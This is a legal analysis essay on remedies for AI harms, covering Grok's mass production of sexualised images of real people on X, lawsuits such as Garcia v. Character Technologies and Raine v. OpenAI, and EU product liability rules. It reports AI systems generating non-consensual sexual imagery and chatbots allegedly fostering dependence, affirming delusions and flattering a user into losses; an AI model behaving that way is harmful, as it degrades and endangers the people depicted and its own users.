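Defamation law often does not cover openly fake pictures, because they can degrade someone without stating anything a viewer would take as fact. In late December 2025, users of the social media site X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok's account posted the results as public replies. Anyone could see that a user had requested the images, but this did little to reduce the humiliation.

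### What the tool did and how researchers counted

On 29 December, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user needed a picture and a short written request, but not the consent of the person shown. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical barriers against undressing people on 14 January.

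The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok over nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. The Center used AI to help classify them. About 65% were sexualised, which implies 3 million in total, and about 0.5% seemed to show children, which implies 23,000.

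The figure for children is based on roughly a hundred pictures in the sample, so chance alone could shift it by a fifth in either direction. The total is not a count of illegal images. The Center did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. It also counted people in swimwear as sexualised, whereas many laws cover only nudity and sexual acts.

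The January restrictions did not stop the problem. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images after users told it that the subjects did not consent. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

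### Making an image and sharing one

Legislators wrote many of the laws on intimate images to stop people from publishing real photographs of former partners out of revenge, and those laws punish sharing. Grok let strangers make sexual images of a person in seconds, and a user could keep an image without publishing it. Which law applies depends on what the user did and what kind of service the company runs.

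| Law | The user | X as a platform | A chatbot outside any platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK intimate image offences | Sharing and, since February 2026, making or requesting | Not the main target | Not the main target |
| UK Online Safety Act | No | Yes | Often no |
| GDPR | Only beyond private use | Yes | Yes, within its territorial scope |
| EU Digital Services Act | No | Yes | Usually no |
| EU AI Act ban, since December 2026 | Only professional use | Yes | Yes |
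| US Take It Down Act | Publishing | Must remove images on request | Usually no |

Sharing a fake intimate image of an adult without consent was already a crime in England and Wales. In June 2025, Parliament also approved an offence of creating such an image or requesting its creation, but the government did not bring it into force until 6 February 2026, after the Grok images had appeared. The new offence closes a loophole on X, where users could argue that they had only typed a request and that Grok's account had published the picture. The law on artificial sexual images of children did not need this change because possessing them was already illegal.

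European Union law still focuses on the sharing of sexual images. As Seck and Maier (2026) point out in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, the EU directive on violence against women covers people who make or alter such images and then make them "accessible to the public". Member states must apply the directive from June 2027 and may go further by punishing the making itself.

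In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, including realistic AI fakes. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publication caused harm or that the publisher intended it to. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. The Act does not punish someone who makes a fake and keeps it, and it does not let victims sue.

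The American statute also does not cover most bikini pictures, because it requires nudity or a sexual act. English law has a wider definition that includes people shown in their underwear, so it may cover some of these images.

### Private individuals and the companies that supply them

Data protection law covers a manipulated photograph because it relates to an identifiable person, even if the body in it is invented. However, the GDPR's exemption for personal and household activity may protect someone who makes a fake of a colleague at home and shows it to nobody. The exemption does not protect a user who posts the fake publicly, just as it did not protect a Swedish woman who mentioned her colleague's injury on her website.

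Under Recital 18 of the GDPR, the exemption for private activities does not cover companies that provide the means for them. xAI could argue instead that its users are the controllers because they choose the photograph and the edit. That argument is weak because xAI designed the editing tool and decides which requests to refuse.

The Court of Justice's December 2025 judgment in *Russmedia* also makes it harder for X to disclaim responsibility. A user of a Romanian website had posted an advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs. The Court held that the website's operator was itself a controller and should have checked advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. The case concerned a marketplace, so X can still argue that a social network with millions of posts an hour needs different rules.

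### Who can send a copyright notice

American copyright law gives some victims a faster remedy. Under section 512 of the Copyright Act, a website can avoid liability for users' infringements if it promptly removes material after the copyright owner sends a notice. If Grok undressed Orla Tierney in a selfie, she could send such a notice, because the altered picture still copies much of her photograph. If Grok used the portrait from her school's website, only the photographer or someone acting for him could send it, even though the harm to her would be the same.

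Researchers at the University of Michigan tested this difference on X in 2024. They posted 50 AI-generated nude pictures of invented people and reported half as copyright infringements and half under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all the pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours but had removed none of the others after more than three weeks. The test was small, but the difference was too large to be due to chance.

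The Take It Down Act should now help people who don't own the photograph, if the fake shows nudity or a sexual act. If it shows someone in a bikini instead, the photographer may still have a better claim than the person pictured. Copyright also fails when a user describes a person in words and the system generates a new picture, because the result may not copy any particular photograph.

### Chatbots outside Britain's online safety law

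Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained why it could not investigate xAI over illegal images created with the standalone version of Grok. The Online Safety Act regulates search services, services that publish pornography and services through which users share content. It does not cover a chatbot if people can talk only to the chatbot, it does not search the web and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, the rules on illegal content generally do not apply to a picture it makes for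 one user unless other users can see it.

Ofcom was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. Those rules protect children from seeing sexual images but do not protect the adults who appear in them. Ofcom said that any change to its powers was a matter for the government and Parliament. Regulators rarely refer an issue to the legislature so explicitly.

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation the same day. It covers both X and xAI, because data protection law does not depend on whether users can see each other's pictures. The ICO can therefore act even if a person's image never left the standalone app. This means the gap in Britain is only partial, though Ofcom has stronger powers to have images taken down.

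### The inquiries so far

| Regulator | Law | Opened in 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | 12 January | No provisional finding |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 26 January | No decision |
| ICO | UK data protection law | 3 February | No decision announced |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | 17 February | No decision announced |

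In October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that some accounts without age verification had been able to see pornography on X. The company fixed this, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without a finding. If Ofcom concludes that X probably broke the law, X will have a chance to respond before Ofcom makes a final decision.

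The European Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform, as the Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms. None of the three annual risk reports X has published assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X should have assessed. Even if X argues that Grok is a separate service, that conclusion is hard to dispute for the images at issue, because Grok's account posted them directly on X.

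X is likely to challenge any fine. An earlier Commission investigation into X's blue checkmarks, among other things, took two years and ended with a fine of €120 million in December 2025. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul that fine, and the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

The Irish inquiry is into X's European company, which has its headquarters in Dublin. It covers whether the company had a legal ground for using Europeans' personal data in these images and whether it assessed the risks beforehand.

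### The EU ban on nudification tools

The Digital Services Act does not cover most of the specialised apps and websites that undress people in photographs, because they are not platforms for sharing. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law". Legislators responded by adding a ban to the AI Act, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

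The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans companies from offering AI systems intended to make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers systems intended to make child sexual abuse material. A company also may not offer a general image generator if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. Suitable measures include filtering requests, checking outputs and acting on reports of misuse. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

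Recital 12 excludes partly nude pictures from the ban if no intimate parts are visible. Seck and Maier had warned in March that the ban might therefore not cover many of the Grok images, such as those of women in bikinis. A broader ban would have been harder to apply, since clothes shops use similar software to let customers try on swimwear. But those customers choose to appear in the pictures, so legislators could have required consent for partly nude pictures too.

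The ban also largely doesn't apply to private users. Article 2(10) of the AI Act, as quoted in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, exempts individuals from the Act's duties for users when they act in a "purely personal non-professional" capacity. This resembles the GDPR's household exemption and likewise leaves the company's duties intact. National criminal law determines whether making an image at home is an offence.

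### Ashley St. Clair's lawsuit

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. She alleges that Grok altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked or in sexual contexts. She also says she asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed and that xAI failed to take them down, as Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports.

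Her main argument is that Grok is a defective product, "unreasonably dangerous as designed", according to The Verge (2026). She also calls it a public nuisance. Under the product theory, she does not have to find the anonymous users who typed the requests, because the wrong is xAI's decision to release the tool without adequate safeguards. She also argues that Grok's pictures are xAI's own content, to avoid Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

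X's restrictions may help her, because if the company could add barriers within about two weeks, a safer design was probably available from the start. xAI can argue that users misused its tool, but American product liability law often holds manufacturers responsible for foreseeable misuse. The type of injury is a greater obstacle, because product liability in the US seldom covers distress alone. Since 2021, New York has also let people sue whoever publishes a sexually explicit digital fake of them. That statute fits the harm better, but xAI could argue that the user published the picture.

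No court appears to have ruled on any of this, because the parties have spent most of the case arguing about which court should hear it. xAI moved the lawsuit to a federal court in New York and sued St. Clair in Texas, claiming she had broken its terms of service by suing elsewhere. She called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026).

In January, the New York judge, Andrew Carter, refused to grant her an immediate order against further images. He later ordered the case moved to Texas, and in July he declined to delay the move while she asked a federal appeals court to intervene (Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)). The appeals court does not appear to have decided yet.

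Four people are suing xAI over sexualised images in San José, California, on behalf of a proposed class. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that the company wants that case heard in Texas too. But in a separate privacy case, a Californian judge refused to send a Grok user's case to Texas because the notice of the terms was too inconspicuous to bind him, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*.

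These disputes depend on a contract, so someone who has never used X or Grok should be in a stronger position. Tierney has not agreed to any terms and could argue that a clause sending disputes to Texas courts does not bind her. Third parties usually have fewer claims than customers, but here they may have more choice about where to sue.

### Why legislators moved faster than they did on face scraping

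| Response | Date | Days after 29 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom opens its investigation | 12 January 2026 | 14 |
| X adds barriers against undressing people | 14 January 2026 | 16 |
| UK offence of creating images takes effect | 6 February 2026 | 39 |
| US duty to remove images takes effect | 19 May 2026 | 141 |
| EU ban takes effect | 2 December 2026 | 338 |

By comparison, the ICO fined Clearview more than two years after the press exposed its face-search service in January 2020. Almost seven years after the exposure, British courts are still considering whether the ICO had jurisdiction.

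The difference is partly luck, because the British offence and the American statute were already on the books when the Grok images appeared, and the American removal duty took effect on a date that Congress had set in advance. The EU ban, by contrast, was a response to the new tools. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Council and Parliament both added the ban in March 2026 to a bill already under negotiation, which the European Commission had proposed without it in November 2025. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, objects that legislators rushed the ban and ignored the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. That criticism has some merit, but the ordinary procedure would probably have taken longer.

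Political agreement was also easier to reach on Grok than on Clearview. Almost nobody defends undressing strangers or children in images, whereas police forces use Clearview and say it helps them solve crimes. Victims could see the Grok images and show them to others, while most people in Clearview's database don't know they are in it. Companies can still sell image generators if sexual images are banned, but a ban on collecting faces without consent would threaten Clearview's whole business.

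Regulators can take enforcement action against X, which has a European headquarters and European revenue, but many nudification sites are harder to reach, as Clearview is. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading sites were still available on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites together received more than six million visits from the EU in October. The only one that seemed to have gone offline was governed by the law of Estonia, an EU member state.

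## Chatbots that harm their own users: Garcia v. Character Technologies

Someone harmed by a chatbot they were talking to should have a better claim under consumer and product liability law than the people in the Grok images, many of whom had never used Grok. But American plaintiffs have first had to argue that a chatbot is a product. New EU rules that take effect on 9 December 2026 treat chatbots as products, but cover only some of the injuries they can cause.

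### The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death

Character.AI is an app where users talk to artificial characters, many modelled on figures from fiction. Sewell Setzer III of Florida began using it in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14. His mental health soon declined severely, according to the complaint as reported in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. He died by suicide in February 2024.

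His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court in Florida that October. The defendants were Character Technologies, which runs the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google. The founders had developed chatbots at Google before starting the company, and Google rehired them in 2024. Garcia alleged that the app manipulated her son with characters that posed as real people and as a romantic partner. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and violation of Florida's consumer protection statute.

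Garcia objected to how the app worked as well as to what its characters told her son. She did so again in testimony to the US Senate, criticising a chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025).

### Whether an app is a product

In most American states, the maker of a defective product is liable even if it was careful, while a service provider is normally liable only for negligence. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was a service producing ideas and expression, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

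American courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled on a case brought by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The court held that product liability covered the physical book but not the information in it. It distinguished earlier rulings that treated faulty aeronautical charts as products, because pilots use charts much as they use a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts because it is software designed to produce words.

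Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss on 21 May 2025. According to Law360, she held that the app was a product "so far as plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia could therefore pursue a claim that the app failed to check users' ages, for example, but not one that a character had expressed a harmful idea.

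This distinction is hard to apply because Setzer's injury happened through conversation. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A company could object that a harmful passage in a book is also possible only because somebody printed it. It may be more useful to ask whether the company could have fixed the problem without suppressing a particular idea. Checking ages or interrupting very long sessions would pass that test, while a rule against characters discussing despair with teenagers would be much closer to regulating content.

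### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

The defendants also relied on the First Amendment, which limits American courts' power to award damages for speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free speech organisation, notes that courts have for decades rejected similar claims against other media. Musicians and film studios, for instance, have defeated lawsuits blaming their work for a suicide or a violent crime.

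Conway was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, according to MTSU, a university that publishes on free speech law. Futurism reports that she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". But she accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech".

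FIRE called her analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that she got the question wrong. The critics have a point, because it is odd to recognise a right to receive speech while leaving open whether there is any speech to receive. But a ruling for the company on this question need not have ended the lawsuit. Courts award damages for defamatory articles, which are also speech, under special rules. Judges would have had to decide how much each claim threatened protected speech, and a claim over missing age checks threatens it less than one over a character's opinions.

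Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let the product liability claims continue against Character Technologies, its founders and Google, and she also let the consumer protection claim continue. She did not rule on Section 230 because Character Technologies had not based its motion on it.

### What the settlement left undecided

In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. Character Technologies and Google also settled with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not publish the terms.

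No jury therefore decided whether the app was defective or whether it had caused Setzer's death. Causation would have been a difficult question, because American courts have traditionally hesitated to hold one party responsible for another person's suicide. No appeals court reviewed what Conway said about products and speech. Other judges may find her order persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

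Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". He also considered the opposite outcome, in which such lawsuits destroy the AI industry. A series of confidential settlements would lead to a third outcome, in which families with strong evidence receive money, companies treat the payments as a cost of business, and the law remains unclear for everyone else.

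In November 2025 Character Technologies stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. That may protect more teenagers than a payment to one family, but the company chose to make the change and, without a court order, could reverse it.

### Raine v. OpenAI and later lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model he used, in a way that encouraged emotional dependence, and that it cut safety testing short to release the model sooner. Like Garcia, they rely on product liability, negligence and a state consumer statute.

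OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said ChatGPT had urged Adam more than a hundred times to seek help, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The terms also required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. OpenAI thus accepted that the conversations took place but blamed how Adam used the product. Under American product liability law, this defence is weaker if the company could have foreseen that use, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to be teenagers in distress.

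Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025. Four concern deaths, and in the other three the users say ChatGPT drove them into delusions or a mental health crisis. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate says ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. Adams was a third party, since it was her son who had the conversations with ChatGPT.

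No court appears to have held OpenAI liable in any of these cases so far. The plaintiffs can take some encouragement from a March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Californian jury found the companies liable for addictive social media platforms that had harmed the mental health of a woman who used them as a child. She had based her case on features such as autoplay and algorithmic recommendations. The companies planned to appeal. The verdict is only a partial guide, because those features are easier to separate from what people post than a chatbot's manner is from its words.

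### When the new EU rules apply

The European Union's new product liability directive treats software as a product, which avoids the main American dispute. The directive does not cover services as such, but a digital service counts as a component if a product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls it, as with live traffic data in a navigation system.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), as corrected, applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so a European family with a case like Garcia's from 2024 could not use it. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have excluded products released that day.

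A chatbot released before the deadline may still come under the directive's rules later, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. The modification may be a software update or the result of an AI system's continuous learning. If no safety law sets a threshold, a modification is substantial when it creates or increases a hazard and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. Replacing the model behind a companion app might qualify.

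Whether the user pays does not matter, as long as the company supplies the chatbot in the course of business. Most people use chatbots for free, so a rule limited to paying customers would exclude many users.

### When a chatbot is defective

Judges must consider all the circumstances when deciding whether a product is as safe as the public at large is entitled to expect. These include the product's design, its foreseeable use, its ability to learn after release and the specific needs of its intended users. An older model is not defective merely because a better one has been released.

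Several of these rules would help a family like the Raines. Foreseeable use includes reasonably predictable misuse, and the recitals mention the behaviour of children as an example. A manufacturer cannot make a dangerous product safe simply by listing its side effects. It also cannot use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. If it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

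The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. After recent lawsuits and research, few companies could plausibly claim this about users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. A court may also reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. The directive does not specify how this applies to someone who harms themselves while ill, so judges will have to decide.

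### Getting at the evidence

A claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but can ask the court to make the company disclose evidence. The court may also require the company to compile information it already has into a new document, such as a summary of its safety tests. Any order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

However, a company that shows it needs evidence for its defence can also ask the claimant to disclose it. In a case about mental health, this may include medical records and private messages, and some people may decide not to sue for that reason.

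Judges must presume that a product is defective if the company withholds evidence it had to disclose, if the product does not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The European Union's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A chatbot that encourages a user's despair in fluent, friendly sentences is not so obviously malfunctioning.

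Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. Courts judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, and there are still few of those for chatbots. Claimants will more often need the separate presumption for technically complex cases, which does not require them to explain how the AI system works.

### The closed list of damage

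Article 6 limits compensation to three groups of damage:

1. death or personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health";
2. damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
3. destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

Someone who suffers one of these can claim all the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law, as do relatives' claims for their own losses.

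Recital 24 leaves pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination to other laws. If a chatbot deletes a user's family photographs, the directive may cover the cost of recovering them, but if it reveals them to strangers, the user has to rely on the GDPR. A user who gets worse advice because of their ethnic origin would have to use equality law.

The recital openly leaves these claims to other laws, which has advantages. Data protection law already provides compensation for distress, and judges would otherwise have to fit the same complaint into two sets of rules. But the recital only preserves claims that already exist under those laws. The EU has also withdrawn the proposed AI Liability Directive, though *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for similar legislation.

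### How many countries have changed their laws

The directive applies to companies only through national law, which each of the 27 member states has to pass by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so by August. Twelve countries had a draft and seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

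Germany's parliament voted on its bill on 8 October, as announced in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the bill passed that day and appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. At least four countries have therefore adopted their laws, and Slovakia and the Netherlands were close to doing so in August. Austria is likely to be late, because its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

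Ireland was among the seven countries that had taken only first steps. If it misses the deadline, an Irish user will not normally be able to enforce the directive against a private company, but Irish judges will have to interpret the 1991 product liability statute in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows. If that does not help, the user might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

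National laws will also differ where the directive gives countries a choice, and possibly where it does not. Finland's draft, for example, does not let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording for the rule on complex cases. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

### One failure and three kinds of loss

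Suppose Orla Tierney, the invented teacher in Cork, starts using a companion chatbot released in 2027, after Ireland has transposed the directive. The company has trained the chatbot to agree with users to keep them talking. Tierney is afraid that her cancer will return, and for weeks the chatbot agrees with her worst fears and encourages her to avoid her friends.

| What Tierney suffers | Product liability directive | What else she might use |
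|---|---|---|
| Depression that a doctor diagnoses | Covered | Negligence |
| Fear and sleeplessness without a diagnosis | Not covered | Data protection law in some cases |
| €20,000 lost on bad financial advice | Not covered | Contract or consumer law |

In the first variant, Tierney can claim for therapy and the salary she loses while she is ill. She still has to show that the chatbot's tendency to agree was a defect and that it contributed to her depression. The company will reply that having had cancer explains her depression. Her conversations with the chatbot will be important evidence because they may show how her mood changed and what the chatbot answered.

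In the second, she may suffer for just as long, but nobody has diagnosed an illness. Under the recitals, psychological damage must be medically certified, affect the person's general state of health and potentially need treatment. This protects companies from claims whenever a chatbot upsets someone. It also disadvantages people who are ill but cannot get a doctor's appointment, although a later diagnosis may still help them.

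Some countries may be more generous to claimants. The Dutch draft does not expressly require psychological harm to be medically recognized, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues note in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025). But Article 3 forbids member states to go beyond the directive unless the directive allows it, so Dutch judges may have to read the requirement into the law.

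Irish negligence law would not help Tierney much, because it generally requires a recognised psychiatric illness too. The GDPR does compensate distress, but only if an infringement of the regulation caused it. She could rely on it if the company had unlawfully used what she said about her health to keep her talking, but not if the company had handled her data properly and the chatbot was simply bad for her. In *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, Boine (2025) uses the example of AI companions to argue that EU law protects people poorly against emotional distress and manipulation, and the second variant supports that argument.

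In the third variant, Tierney mentions an investment that promises to double her money, the chatbot praises her judgement, and she loses €20,000. She cannot recover the money under the directive, even if the chatbot was defective, because the loss did not result from an injury, damaged property or lost data. She could recover the same amount if she had lost it in salary because of diagnosed depression.

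As a customer, Tierney can use EU rules on digital services to demand a correction, a lower price or an end to the contract if the chatbot is not what the company promised. These remedies would at most return her subscription fee. To recover the €20,000, she would need to claim damages under Irish contract law or show a misleading commercial practice, such as advertising the chatbot as a reliable financial adviser. Both claims would probably fail against the maker of a companion app that never offered financial advice.

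### Deficient services in India

India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 applies its product liability rules to services as well as products. A consumer can claim compensation from a manufacturer, seller or service provider for harm caused by a defective product or a deficient service. A deficiency can be a fault or imperfection in the service, or negligence that causes loss or injury. Character Technologies therefore could not have avoided those rules by arguing that it provided a service.

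The Indian list of harms is nevertheless similar to the European one. It includes injury, illness, death and damage to property. Mental agony counts only if it accompanies one of these, so Tierney's distress without a diagnosis would probably not qualify. The list excludes economic loss, but Kumar and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's false information about a refund policy could be a deficiency in the service. So a customer who lost money might have an ordinary complaint about the service, even without a product liability claim.

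The Act does not cover free services, which may exclude most chatbot users. Kumar and colleagues knew of no AI-related consumer cases in India's courts, and thought this might be because enforcement agencies have limited technical expertise and public awareness is low.

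## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Megan Garcia could sue over a product her son had used. Most of the other people harmed in the eight cases had no such connection to the company, and the laws they turned to often protected other people. The table lists the main obstacle under each of the four laws, using the terms introduced with Orla Tierney, and the law that finally helped, if any did.

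| Case | Copyright | Data protection | Consumer law | Product liability | Law that gave a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview: faces | Wrong claimant | EU: covered, fines unpaid. UK: refused as work for foreign states, then reversed | Vermont's claim went ahead | Wrong kind of damage | BIPA, mainly for Illinois residents |
| Lovo: cloned voices | Wrong subject matter | No general US law | Went ahead | Wrong kind of damage | None: bankruptcy halted the case |
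| Greene: imitated voice | Wrong subject matter | No general US law | Went ahead | Wrong kind of damage | None yet: publicity claim pending |
| Meta: training on posts | Wrong claimant | Covered, but an urgent ruling allowed the training | Wrong claimant, except for users | Wrong kind of damage | GDPR: objection to future training |
| Getty: photographs | Wrong place | Wrong subject matter | Wrong claimant | Wrong kind of damage | Trade mark law, for Getty's watermarks |
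| Holmen and Walters: false statements | Wrong subject matter | Holmen: undecided. Walters: no general US law | Wrong claimant | Wrong kind of damage | None |
| Grok: sexual images | Wrong claimant, except for selfies | Inquiries open | Wrong claimant | Undecided | Take It Down Act: removal of nude or sexual images |
| Garcia: chatbot and suicide | Wrong subject matter | No general US law | Went ahead | Went ahead for design, not for ideas | None by judgment: the parties settled |

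Many of these entries are based on the wording of a law rather than a ruling, because nobody brought the claim. In the Clearview, Lovo, Getty and Garcia cases, judges held that one of the four laws did not cover at least part of the harm. In Greene's case, a judge also held that copyright did not cover the voice, but this helped Greene because it allowed his state claims to proceed.

Product liability fails in six of the eight cases, each time because it does not cover the kind of damage involved. The table cannot be used to estimate how often this happens with AI harms in general, because disputes tend to become well known when the law is unclear.

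### Who can claim, and where they live

People who had dealt with the company usually had more claims than people who had not. Garcia could use product liability and consumer law, and the Lovo actors had a contract. Consumer law helped people who were not customers only where a statute let someone other than a customer sue, such as Vermont's attorney general or the actors as Lovo's competitors.

Customers also have a disadvantage, because a company's terms can restrict where they bring a claim. Microsoft's terms required Jeffery Battle to go to private arbitration, and xAI has used its terms to move a lawsuit to Texas. Third parties do better when a law specifically protects the person depicted, as BIPA does in Illinois and the Civil Rights Law does in New York.

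Place of residence mattered most in the Clearview settlement, which gave Illinois residents ten shares and people in most other states one. The one-share group's claims rested on the laws of 46 states and territories. Hamilton thought such differences would make a suitable nationwide order against Clearview "just about impossible". BIPA could not support such an order either, because only the Illinois residents had sued under it.

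Even BIPA is now worth less to claimants. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) describes *Clay v. Union Pacific*, in which the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled on 1 April 2026 that Illinois's limit of one recovery per person covers lawsuits already pending when the state adopted it. The judges regarded the limit as a procedural change, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois’ Biometric Privacy Law Amendment Deemed Retroactive* (2026). A worker whose employer had negligently scanned a finger 500 times can now seek $1,000, down from $500,000 before the change.

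### Models said to contain nothing

Stability AI argued that its trained model held no copies of photographs, and Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models hold no personal data. If a developer wins on both points, neither copyright nor data protection law covers its finished model. People can then use those laws only to challenge the training, which may have happened abroad, or what the model produces. Getty's British copyright claim ran into difficulty because Getty could not show that Stability had trained the model in Britain and conceded that the model stored no copies.

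A model may hold personal data without holding a copy of a creative work, or the reverse. One that has memorised a stranger's telephone number holds personal data but no creative work, while one that has memorised a poem about the sea may hold a copy but nothing about any living person. The answer to both questions also varies between models. Researchers have recovered most of a novel from some models but very little from another, so it is wrong to say that models in general contain none of their training data. A model may still contain nothing from a particular person's blog post, and the developer is much better placed to check this than the person who wrote it.

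### Rights that nobody enforces

The law covered the harm in both the Clearview and Lovo cases, but European regulators are not known to have collected their fines from Clearview, and Lovo went bankrupt.

Insurance might have helped in a case like Lovo's. But the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, points out in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) that legal uncertainty can make insurance hard to obtain, which may leave injured people without help.

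Small harms create another difficulty. In *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026), the UK Supreme Court has to decide whether data protection claims must reach a threshold of seriousness before anyone receives damages. The case concerns 432 current and former Sussex police officers whose pension administrator posted their annual statements, including dates of birth, national insurance numbers and salaries, to old addresses. The court had not ruled by October 2026.

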